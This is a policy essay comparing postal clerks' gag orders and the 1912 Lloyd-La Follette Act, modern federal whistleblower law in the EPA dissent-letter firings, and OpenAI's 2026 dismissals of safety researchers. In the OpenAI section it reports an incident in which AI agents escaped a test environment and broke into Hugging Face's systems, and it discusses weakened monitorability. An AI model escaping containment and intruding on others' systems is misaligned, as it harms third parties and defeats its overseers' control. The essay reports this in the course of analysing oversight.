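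Wilson justified his gag order by saying that the government paid postal workers to handle the mail and that he would himself give Congress any information it wanted. An organisation has an interest in presenting a consistent position, especially when employees are lobbying for their own pay. But a gag order also lets the head of a department decide whether Congress hears about the department's failures.

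NALC describes the 1895 order as poorly enforced and widely ignored. Milov agrees that it was hard to enforce, but thinks it served mainly as a pretext for removing clerks who organised unions. When nearly everyone breaks a rule, a manager can choose whom to punish and truthfully cite the violation as the reason.

The letter carriers' union protested to Roosevelt about the 1902 order, and when he refused to withdraw it, the union decided to live with it. Its representatives talked privately to friendly members of Congress, knowing they faced punishment if anyone found out. Women in the carriers' families formed a national auxiliary in 1905, which took up some of the campaigning the carriers could not do openly.

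### The mail cars

The railway mail clerks had more urgent information to pass on, about the danger of their work. About 15,000 of them sorted letters on moving trains. Many had memorized the routes for 5,000 to 10,000 post offices, and the department examined them every six months. The Post Office leased their cars from the railroads. These were usually old wooden baggage cars, although the railroads had begun to build other cars of steel. The mail cars ran behind the engine, where a wreck could crush them and their oil lamps could then set the wood on fire. In 1909 accidents killed 27 clerks, the highest number on record, seriously injured 98 and slightly injured 617.

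The clerks' position was close to that of AI safety staff. They knew first-hand of a danger that outsiders rarely saw and that affected passengers and the mail as well as the clerks themselves. Their employer wanted to keep what the 1906 order called "respectful relations" with the companies that owned the cars. The clerks called the ban on discussing accidents the "wreck gag", and Milov uses that name for both this order and a similar one from Taft's Postmaster General.

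One large difference is that assessing the cars was not part of the clerks' job, whereas giving advice is part of a safety researcher's job.

Clerks could still report their concerns to their superiors. One in Texas did so after a colleague died in a car known to be unsafe. His superiors replied that the department did not control how railroads built their cars, and that men who did not want to take the necessary risks had no place in the service. Another clerk complained about the condition of his car to the superintendent in St. Paul, who got his information from an employee of the Great Northern Railway. The railway said the clerk had "given us trouble in the past". The superintendent suggested that the clerk was exaggerating and should be "a little more conservative", and the clerk later lost his job.

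The department had a channel for safety complaints, and these two clerks used it as instructed. Their complaints went to officials who did not want to act on them, and those officials learned who was complaining.

### Urban Walter and the *Harpoon*

In 1909 Urban Walter, a 28-year-old mail clerk with a lung complaint that the dusty cars made worse, started a magazine to fight the wreck gag. He called it the *Harpoon*, "a magazine that hurts", and produced it at a small print shop in Phoenix during his time off. He sent an advance copy of the first issue to Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock and advised him to read it carefully. The department replied that it had accepted Walter's resignation, which he had not offered.

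The department treated the dismissal as a resignation, so it did not have to give a reason. Any removal protection has to address this tactic, because a rule about dismissals doesn't help someone whose employer says she left by choice.

Dismissal also freed Walter to speak, because the gag orders applied only to employees, whereas a confidentiality agreement can bind a researcher long after she leaves. He published a photograph of a dead rat that a clerk had found in the drinking water on his car, and the department dismissed that clerk too. Walter counted more than 10,000 of the service's 16,500 men as subscribers by 1911. That year postal inspectors in Denver intercepted a special issue against the gag orders, and Walter was under arrest until he agreed to cover the offending passages. He covered them with black ribbon, advertised "Censored Matter Inside", and printed 200,000 copies of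 the next regular issue.

The department also punished other clerks for supporting him or for organising. In Seattle, an inspector gave the editor of a satirical postal newspaper three days to show why he should keep his job, partly because the paper had urged readers to subscribe to the *Harpoon*. The editor lost his job. George Nichols had worked on the mail trains for 22 years when his supervisors began asking whether he belonged to a clerks' protective association. He refused to answer at first, and when he admitted it, they removed him for "conduct detrimental to the welfare of the service". The department demoted Carl Van Dyke in early 1911 for stirring up discontent among his colleagues. He resigned, won an office in the Railway Mail Association, the clerks' main organisation, and was elected to Congress in 1914.

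### The Quackenbush file

The best-documented dismissal is that of Charles Quackenbush, a Boston clerk with 12 years' service. In the spring of 1911 he ran for president of his division of the Railway Mail Association, promising to oppose the gag orders and to make the *Harpoon* the association's official magazine. His opponent, the sitting president, told a postal inspector that Quackenbush had met organisers from the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's largest union federation. The department dismissed Quackenbush for "disloyalty" and a "disposition to create strife".

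Quackenbush's record made his dismissal hard to defend. The department had given him marks of 93 to 95 for examinations, work, attendance and habits. His own superintendent had not expected the dismissal and did not know what to tell him when he asked why. The inspector, Lawrence Leatherman, went looking for faults and found that Quackenbush had hit a colleague in 1908 over a joke about his wife. Nobody had brought charges over it until Quackenbush stood for office. Leatherman also wrote that the dismissal would have "a very beneficial effect upon the remaining clerks", who had begun criticising the department.

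That sentence, from the department's own files, is close to a confession of motive. Quackenbush could not have obtained it. It came out because two senators and a congressman asked for information on the case in response to press reports and complaints from constituents. The resulting 265-page report, published in May 1912, showed how inspectors had used informants and assembled a pretext.

Taft had already given way in April 1912, when he decided that the offence deserved no more than a year's suspension without pay. Quackenbush, who had meanwhile won his election by 563 votes to 328, had already served that year, and Taft allowed him to return. But Quackenbush had lost a year's wages, and Taft still regarded his conduct as an offence.

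### A union, a Congress and a danger people could see

Quackenbush got his job back under the old rules, because members of Congress had taken an interest in him. The AFL wanted a statute, so it drafted a bill, and its president, Samuel Gompers, persuaded a House committee to hold hearings. The federation had been trying to recruit postal workers since the 1890s and expected to gain members if the department could no longer dismiss people for joining. Gompers also argued that the government's hostility encouraged private employers to fight unions harder. The National Association of Manufacturers, which seems to have seen the same connection, sent a representative to oppose the bill.

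Congress had its own reasons to object to the gag orders. The House was considering a law to replace wooden mail cars with steel ones, and the clerks who worked in the cars could not tell Congress about them. AFL secretary Frank Morrison pointed out that the government was also paying the railroads for the cars, perhaps too much. Gompers said the orders might as well have forbidden members of Congress to ask for the information.

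Joseph Stewart, a senior Post Office official, defended the orders by saying that clerks kept their right to petition Congress and only had to send their petitions through the head of the department. A congressman asked what was left of the right if the superior suppressed the petition. Stewart could point only to the executive's discretion. Van Dyke also testified, and said he would not have dared to testify if he had wanted his job back. He read out letters from clerks about the state of their mail cars.

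Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, who was challenging Taft for the Republican presidential nomination, sent a questionnaire to all 15,000 clerks. Postal inspectors tried to find out who had answered it. La Follette displayed opened envelopes in the Senate as evidence that someone had been reading his mail. The replies described clerks being dismissed for joining unions, meeting organisers and publicising insanitary conditions. In Chicago, four clerks had died of tuberculosis, probably caught at work, and the department had dismissed the clerk who spoke about it publicly.

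Taft tried to head off legislation by changing the rules himself, but Congress passed the 1912 law anyway. In December 1911 he restored the requirement that employees get written reasons for their dismissal and time to answer them. The following April he required department heads to forward employees' petitions to Congress without delay, though they could add comments.

### What the Lloyd-La Follette Act provided

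The Lloyd-La Follette Act became law on 24 August 1912 as a section of the postal appropriations bill. It had four main provisions.

The first allowed removal from the classified service only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service". This made the just-cause rule statutory, so a president could no longer cancel it by order. But the wording matches the standard Roosevelt had used to loosen McKinley's rule ten years earlier, and a department can describe most criticism of itself as bad for its efficiency.

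The 1912 Act required the department to give an employee facing removal written charges and a chance to reply. It expressly did not require the department to hear witnesses or hold a trial.

The third protected postal employees from dismissal or demotion for belonging to a union, as long as the union did not require them to strike against the government. Gompers helped write that condition, which reassured senators who feared a postal strike.

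The fourth guaranteed civil servants the right to petition Congress, individually or together, and to "furnish information" to either chamber, its committees or its members. Milov calls this the first statutory protection for whistleblowers.

The Act would not have helped all the clerks whose dismissals led to it. Nichols had the best case, because his supervisors removed him when he admitted, under questioning, that he belonged to an association. Walter's case would have been harder, since the fourth provision covered information given to Congress and he had published his in a magazine. The St. Paul clerk's complaint to his superintendent about a bad car most resembles a researcher's internal advice against a release, but the Act gave it no specific protection. He had neither joined a union nor written to Congress, so he could have relied only on the general requirement of cause.

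The general requirement was weak because the department decided what counted as cause. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) finds that the Commission's opinions on the rules were only advisory for its first fifty years, and that courts kept deferring to departments, as the Supreme Court had in *Keim*. As late as 1949, in *Carter v. Forrestal*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an Army Department employee for failing to pay personal debts and refused to consider whether the debts had affected the employee's work. Employees had no independent body to appeal to until Congress began to create one in 1944, at first only for veterans.

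The Act prohibited removal for two specific motives and required just cause and written reasons, but it did not provide an independent tribunal. Handler notes some evidence that departments often followed the civil service statutes in practice, even though no court would force them to.

### Who wanted the protection enforced

The Act did give a dismissed clerk two allies that the Post Office could not dismiss, the unions and Congress. The more radical railway mail clerks soon joined the AFL, the Railway Mail Association followed in 1917, and by the end of the decade every branch of the postal service had some tie to the federation. A union that depended on these members had good reason to take up a case like Nichols's. Congress had reason to protect people who brought it information, and it controlled the department's budget.

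AI safety staff would need allies like the ones the clerks had in Congress, but some of the conditions that helped the clerks in 1912 are missing. Congress could count the clerks who had died, and anyone could understand why a wooden car was more dangerous than a steel one. A researcher who advises against a release is usually warning about harm that has not happened yet, on evidence that few legislators could assess. A regulator with its own technical staff might want her information as much as Congress wanted the clerks', but one that never asked for it would have little reason to defend her.

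Such allies can also turn against employees. Handler shows that in the late 1940s the main pressure to dismiss federal employees for supposed disloyalty came from Congress. The Civil Service Commission, which had been too weak to help the mail clerks, was by then giving accused employees hearings and appeals, and members of Congress accused it of clearing too many of them.

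## Federal employees who dissent today

Unlike the 1912 law, the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 gave most federal employees an independent tribunal that could review and reverse a dismissal. Congress abolished the Civil Service Commission, which had both advised managers and judged their decisions, and divided its work among new bodies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets personnel policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board, whose three members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, hears employees' appeals. The Special Counsel investigates retaliation and can ask the board to correct it.

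A career employee therefore has some version of every protection on the ladder, from a ban on firing for certain motives to reinstatement. In 2025, staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed all of these protections after they signed a public letter criticizing the agency's leadership.

### A removal, step by step

On 30 June 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin received a "Declaration of Dissent" whose signers accused the Trump administration of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission. Tom Luben, a senior health scientist who had worked for the EPA in North Carolina since 2007, signed it by name. Gordon's *N.C. scientists fight EPA firings over petition criticizing Trump, Zeldin policies* describes what happened to him.

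The agency could remove Luben only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", the standard in section 7513 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which is nearly the same as the 1912 wording. The agency must normally give 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, and at least seven days to answer orally and in writing.

Luben's notice came on 29 August and contained a single charge, "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee", for signing the letter. The official proposing his removal acknowledged that his latest performance rating was "distinguished", but wrote that his public criticism was incompatible with representing the agency. Ten days later Luben answered the charge on a video call with the EPA's chief financial officer, a Trump appointee who would make the decision. He said he had signed mainly because the agency was dismantling its research office. She confirmed his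 removal on 2 October, and it took effect the next day.

The deciding official must also weigh whether a lighter penalty would do. In a redacted removal decision from the same episode, EPA (2025) gave "considerable weight" to the employee's distinguished rating, awards and clean record, but found that the seriousness of the offence outweighed them. The employee argued that the First Amendment protected the signature. The agency treated this as a failure to take responsibility and counted it as a reason for removal.

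A dismissed employee normally has 30 days to appeal to the board. An administrative judge hears the case first. The agency has to prove the conduct it charged and show that discipline serves the efficiency of the service and that the penalty is reasonable. The board can order reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and a corrected personnel file.

An employee who suspects retaliation for whistleblowing can instead complain to the Special Counsel, then appeal to the board if that office closes the complaint or has not acted within 120 days. In that appeal, the board decides only whether the dismissal was retaliation, not whether the agency had good cause.

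Employees on probation, usually in their first year, cannot normally appeal to the board against a dismissal at all.

### Proving the motive

Before 1989, courts often required a whistleblower to prove that a disclosure was a significant or even the predominant reason for a dismissal. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 replaced this with the contributing-factor test, which requires the employee to show only that the disclosure played some part. Congress made the test easier to meet in 1994. An employee can now meet it by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection.

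The agency must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. Since *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), the board has considered how strong the agency's evidence for its stated reason is, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had disclosed nothing.

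This would change a good deal for the hypothetical researcher dismissed for "poor judgement" three weeks after she advised against a release. If she worked for the government and her advice counted as a protected disclosure, the timing would probably establish her side of the case. Her manager would then need solid evidence of the poor judgement, preferably from before her report, and some sign that he had dismissed other people for similar mistakes. The clerk in *Keim*, by contrast, could not get a court in 1900 to review whether he had actually been inefficient, the reason given for his dismissal.

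The contributing-factor test deals with hidden motives, but the EPA told Luben in writing that it was dismissing him for signing the letter. His case depends on whether the law protected the letter, which the test does not address.

### Disagreement with a lawful decision

The 1989 Act protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In 2012 Congress wrote a limit into the definition of a disclosure. According to the U.S. Code, the term excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure is evidence of one of the following:

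- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

An agency must be able to choose between lawful options without giving job protection to everyone who preferred a different one. But the same exclusion would deny that protection to a researcher who advises that a lawful release is unwise or should wait a month.

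A dissenting employee's best chance of protection is the exception for danger. She need not be right. It is enough that a disinterested observer with her information could reasonably have reached the same conclusion, so she could be protected even though most risky releases end without an incident. The danger must still be substantial and specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A finding that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards fail to stop it, might well qualify. A warning that the tests are too weak to rule out such help probably would not, even where it more accurately describes what the staff know.

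The statute covers disclosures that employees make as part of their normal duties, which the First Amendment has not protected since *Garcetti*. Employees whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also prove that the agency acted in reprisal. A model tester might not have to prove this, since she investigates a product rather than misconduct, but the point is arguable.

| Act of dissent by a federal employee | First Amendment | Whistleblower law |
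|---|---|---|
| Signing a public letter about agency policy, off duty | May protect it, if the public interest in the speech outweighs the disruption | Protects it only within the listed exceptions |
| Advising against a lawful decision, as part of the job | No protection | Protects it only within the listed exceptions |
| Reporting a violation or a specific danger, as part of the job | No protection | Protects it |
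| Refusing an order | Rarely protects it | Protects it if obeying would break a law, rule or regulation |

An EPA scientist who criticises the administrator in a petition may therefore have a better constitutional claim than one who puts the same criticism in a memo to a supervisor. A rule for AI developers modelled on this would give staff a reason to go public first, when most developers, and probably most regulators, would want them to raise concerns internally first.

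### How dissenters fare

Federal whistleblowers have a poor record in court. Between 1994 and 2012, the Federal Circuit, which then heard almost all of their appeals, ruled for the whistleblower on the merits in three of more than 200 cases. Partly in response, Congress passed the 2012 amendments, which let whistleblowers take their cases to other appeals courts for two years. Congress later made that option permanent.

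Most appeals to the board end without a ruling on the merits, because the judge dismisses them, often for lack of jurisdiction, or the parties settle. Agencies have typically won about four in five of the appeals that judges decide on the merits. That figure includes appeals by employees who were fired for good reason, so a whistleblower with strong evidence has a better chance than one in five. In the late 2010s, the Special Counsel received around 4,000 complaints a year and obtained a little over 300 favourable outcomes, many of them short of reinstatement.

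Winning can also take years. Teresa Chambers, whose case produced the test for danger, was chief of the United States Park Police. She told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and a busy parkway less safe. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004, and the board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011. The department was without its critic for more than six years, and during that time other employees considering whether to speak out could see what had happened to her.

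Her case went through the board when it had enough members to decide cases. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

### The EPA signers

The day after the declaration appeared, Justina Fugh, head of the EPA's ethics office, concluded that the signers were exercising their First Amendment rights, according to internal emails reported in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* (Bogardus, 2026). On 2 July Nate Nichols, an EPA employment lawyer, advised against any action that staff could see as retaliation and wrote that the declaration was "likely protected speech" (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning*). The next day the EPA put between 140 and 150 employees on leave. While they were away, it searched their work computers and email accounts and made them answer a survey about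 whether they had used government equipment to sign.

Counts of the dismissals that followed differ. The employees' union told Bogardus that the agency had removed nine employees for misconduct, dismissed six probationers and suspended more than 50 people for two weeks without pay. In a letter, 22 senators put the dismissals at 20, including seven probationers (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). Democracy Forward, a legal group representing the probationers, said that more than 30 signers escaped discipline because they were union representatives.

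The agency said it dismissed those employees because they had "public-facing" roles, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). They included a biologist, an epidemiologist and a coordinator of hazardous waste clean-ups. Six of them appealed to the board in December 2025, arguing that the EPA had violated the First Amendment, retaliated against them for their perceived politics, punished them more harshly than other signers and fired them without cause. By April 2026, lawyers had also filed 15 complaints with the Special Counsel, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026).

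The seven probationers could not appeal to the board, so in summer 2026 they sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois. They allege that the EPA picked them because they had fewer protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). According to the lawsuit, two of them signed on their own phones outside working hours (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2026).

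By early December 2026, more than a year after the dismissals, no ruling on any of them had been reported. Luben has taken a job at the University of Michigan and wants back pay and a corrected record. John Darling, a biologist who worked at the same site, still wants his job back.

The emails are the best evidence the signers have, and like the Quackenbush file, they came from the employer's own records. Reporters obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the EPA said it should never have released the lawyer's advice, which it called preliminary. No such law applies to a private AI developer. A dismissed researcher would have to sue and demand the documents, and the company could usually withhold its lawyers' advice. Even with the emails, the signers may lose. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer whom Bogardus interviewed, pointed out that an employee can comply with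 ethics rules and still break another agency policy, and that the charge of unbecoming conduct is very broad.

Other agencies reacted differently to similar letters. PEER, a group that represents some of the dismissed EPA staff, says that most signers at the National Institutes of Health, and those at NASA and the National Science Foundation, were not punished. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. These agencies all worked under the same statutes and president, so much depended on who ran each one.

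The signers have allies in Congress, as the mail clerks did, but in 2026 those allies were in the minority. Zeldin testified in April that he had "acted on the advice of counsel". In July, House Democrats accused him of misleading them and demanded the internal records (Borst, 2026, *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*), but they had no power to compel him to hand anything over.

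### A weaker board and fewer protected posts

The signers' appeals reached the board during a dispute over its independence. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the board, and Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, although the law let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lower courts briefly reinstated both. In May 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, let Harris's removal stand while her case continued. In December a federal appeals court held that the president could remove board members at will, which means he can dismiss the people who judge firings by his own appointees.

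The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from April to October 2025. Administrative judges kept deciding cases, but nobody could rule on petitions for review. Since October the board has had two of its three members, enough to act if they agree. Darling's lawyer told Gordon that if they split over an EPA case, a ruling might take four years. The board does sometimes rule for employees, as in *Denise Davis v. Department of Defense* (2026), where the two members upheld a judge's decision to reverse a termination.

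The Special Counsel's office has had an acting head, Jamieson Greer, who is also the US trade representative. In April 2025, PEER complained to the office about other EPA staff whom the agency had put on indefinite leave. Nine months later, one of the group's lawyers said the complaint had gone "absolutely nowhere" (*Trump admin clips EPA oversight amid deregulatory blitz*). The EPA also ended most of its union contracts after an executive order by Trump, which removed the right to take grievances to arbitration. In September 2026 the union sued, claiming that the agency ended the contracts partly to make the signers easier to discipline (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

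Some employees have lost the right to appeal. An OPM rule that took effect in March 2026 created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. Once the president moves a post into this category, the agency can dismiss its holder without notice, a chance to reply or an appeal to the board. OPM expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the workforce. The rule still forbids dismissals based on political loyalty or whistleblowing, but it leaves each agency to police itself, a defect it shares with the Pendleton Act's fifth principle.

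If developers sorted their staff in the same way, the researchers with the most influence over release decisions would lose protection first.

The administration has also dismissed people without using the new category, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, overrides the civil service statutes for some posts. In *Jackler v. Department of Justice*, decided in early 2026, the Merit Systems Protection Board considered the dismissal of two senior immigration judges. It later relied on that decision to find that it had no jurisdiction over similar claims by other immigration judges. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) called it unusual for the board to take up such a constitutional question.

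Federal courts have been less receptive. In June the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to the Article II dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, held that such dismissals violated both the separation of powers and civil service law. He wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

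### The case for easier removal

The government's main argument is that voters choose a president to set policy, so officials who obstruct that policy thwart the voters' choice. Robert Moffit, a former assistant director of OPM, told Lucas (2026, *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*) that employees who cannot work for the president's agenda should resign. The EPA said that it could not fulfil its mission if it tolerated staff who undermined or misrepresented that agenda.

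The practical complaint, that federal employees are too hard to remove, has more evidence behind it. In a board survey that the White House cited in 2025, only 41% of supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only 26% for poor performance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2015 that removing a permanent employee for poor performance typically took six months to a year, and sometimes longer. Managers who expect such delays may leave incompetent people in place, which would be dangerous on a safety team.

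The signers' lawyers reply that signing a letter at home does not obstruct anything. Luben had not refused an assignment, and his superiors still considered his work distinguished. His removal took only five weeks from notice to decision, so the existing procedure did not stop an agency determined to remove him. The survey supports better training and faster hearings at least as strongly as it supports abolishing appeals.

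The democratic argument applies poorly to an AI developer, whose chief executive is not elected. A version of it still applies, because the people legally responsible for a company need staff who will carry out decisions they argued against. That is a reason to let a developer dismiss a researcher who sabotages a release, but a much weaker reason to let it dismiss her for advising against one. If she resigned, as Moffit proposes, the company would lose the person best placed to notice if the model began to do what she had warned about.

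## Dismissals at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In several cases since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed someone who had raised concerns about safety or security and gave a different reason for the dismissal. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says the company gave him one reason, orally, with no details. When the EPA removed Tom Luben about a year earlier, it had to put the charge in writing and hear his answer first.

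### Three researchers and their work

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the week of 28 September 2026. On the Monday of that week, it had confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. All three worked on teams that focus on safety and on making models follow human intentions, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

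Two of them had been dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was their technical contact. The organisations had six days, and critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). METR published its findings in late August.

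Balesni also helped investigate the attack, and he worked across the company on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow what a model is doing and why, for example by reading its written reasoning. This was already a public controversy. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. He was also troubled by reports that changes at OpenAI had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit. Three days later Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access.

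According to a letter that Wang, Korbak and Balesni later published, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for such a slowdown in July. In September, all three posted on X in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, according to a CNBC story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

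The dispute was mainly about how much outside evaluators could learn and whether people could keep monitoring the models. None of this was advice against a particular release, so a rule protecting only dissent from release decisions might not have covered any of the three, although evaluators' findings and monitoring both inform decisions about what is safe to release.

### Three different explanations

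Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. It did not tell him which messages it objected to or when he had sent them, and "nothing was put in writing". He pointed out that talking to METR had been his job.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in an exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied ever sharing. According to the researchers' letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and board members and executives supported his work. Balesni invited OpenAI to send him any specific concerns in writing, but predicted that it would not because, he said, the dismissals were "pretextual".

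Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, a reason unrelated to evaluators. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has defended the dismissals together, as the result of one investigation, but an outsider would need to review them as three separate cases. The reviewer could largely check Wang's account against the email system's logs and her request to IT. Korbak's case depends on what his employer allowed him to tell METR. That may be hard to establish even with every document available because, according to the letter, the investigation was "without precedent" and the policies for it were still being written while it went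 on. If so, any rule he broke may have been unclear or not yet written at the time.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. They denied any part in a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about designs that made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They warned that the dismissals, and how the company was talking about them, had made former colleagues afraid to work as they had before.

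According to TechCrunch's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the letter called on OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and continue supporting open discussion with outside researchers. These requests concern policy, and nobody reported a request for reinstatement.

OpenAI responded on X the next day. It said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' contributions, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees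 for raising concerns." A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct". The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies it meant. An employer may have good reason not to publish details, which could reveal the secrets it is trying to protect or expose it to a defamation claim. But that would not have stopped the company from telling Korbak himself, in writing, what he had done wrong.

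Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the relationship continued, and in November OpenAI announced METR as one of four embedded assessors. That counts against the idea that the company dismissed its researchers to keep evaluators out altogether. It fits better with the possibility that the researchers really had shared too much, that OpenAI preferred evaluators to work through formal protocols instead of through sympathetic employees, or both.

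### The Signal chats

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the encrypted app Signal (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Bloomberg had earlier reported that at least some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

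Disappearing messages can look like concealment, so an investigator who finds them in chats with an outsider has reason to ask what they contained. But many people use them routinely for privacy. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can prove whether they contained a secret. That lack of evidence would hurt the researchers more under a forbidden-motive rule and the company more under a just-cause rule, which would require it to prove its grounds for dismissal.

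OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Safety researchers also have to know things that would be valuable to a rival or a foreign government, and many have argued that AI developers guard such information too loosely. Any protection for dissent would have to let a company dismiss someone who gives away model designs, even if that person has also criticised the company.

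Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, reserved judgement on the dismissals but doubted that the law protected the researchers. In comments that Nolan quotes, he wrote that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect them. An employee allowed to share secrets with any group that says it is concerned with safety could in effect share them with almost anyone.

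That objection is weaker when the employer has invited the outside group in. METR had OpenAI's permission to investigate, and so did Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked. A rule could protect communication with company-approved evaluators, within the scope of their work, without protecting leaks to the public. We still don't know whether the Signal chats fell within that scope.

### Congress asks questions

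Members of Congress took up the case, as they had for Charles Quackenbush in 1911. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about his decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted a promise that it would not fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

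Quackenbush's supporters had obtained his file from the Post Office, which depended on Congress for its budget. OpenAI does not depend on Congress for its budget, and Casar's party was in the minority in the House, so he could ask the company for documents but not compel it to produce them. Regulators with stronger powers had opened inquiries at about the time of the dismissals, though not into the dismissals themselves. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models, and the Federal Trade Commission began to look at safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Either inquiry might turn up evidence about the researchers' work.

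In their letter, the Democrats also described an earlier episode closer to the usual meaning of dissent. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had used an internal channel to warn executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

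### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. This is the closest known case to a dismissal for dissent from a release decision. She lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's story.

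Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger federal protection for AI whistleblowers, present the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. The public evidence is the timing, the accusation and her denial, which fit either account.

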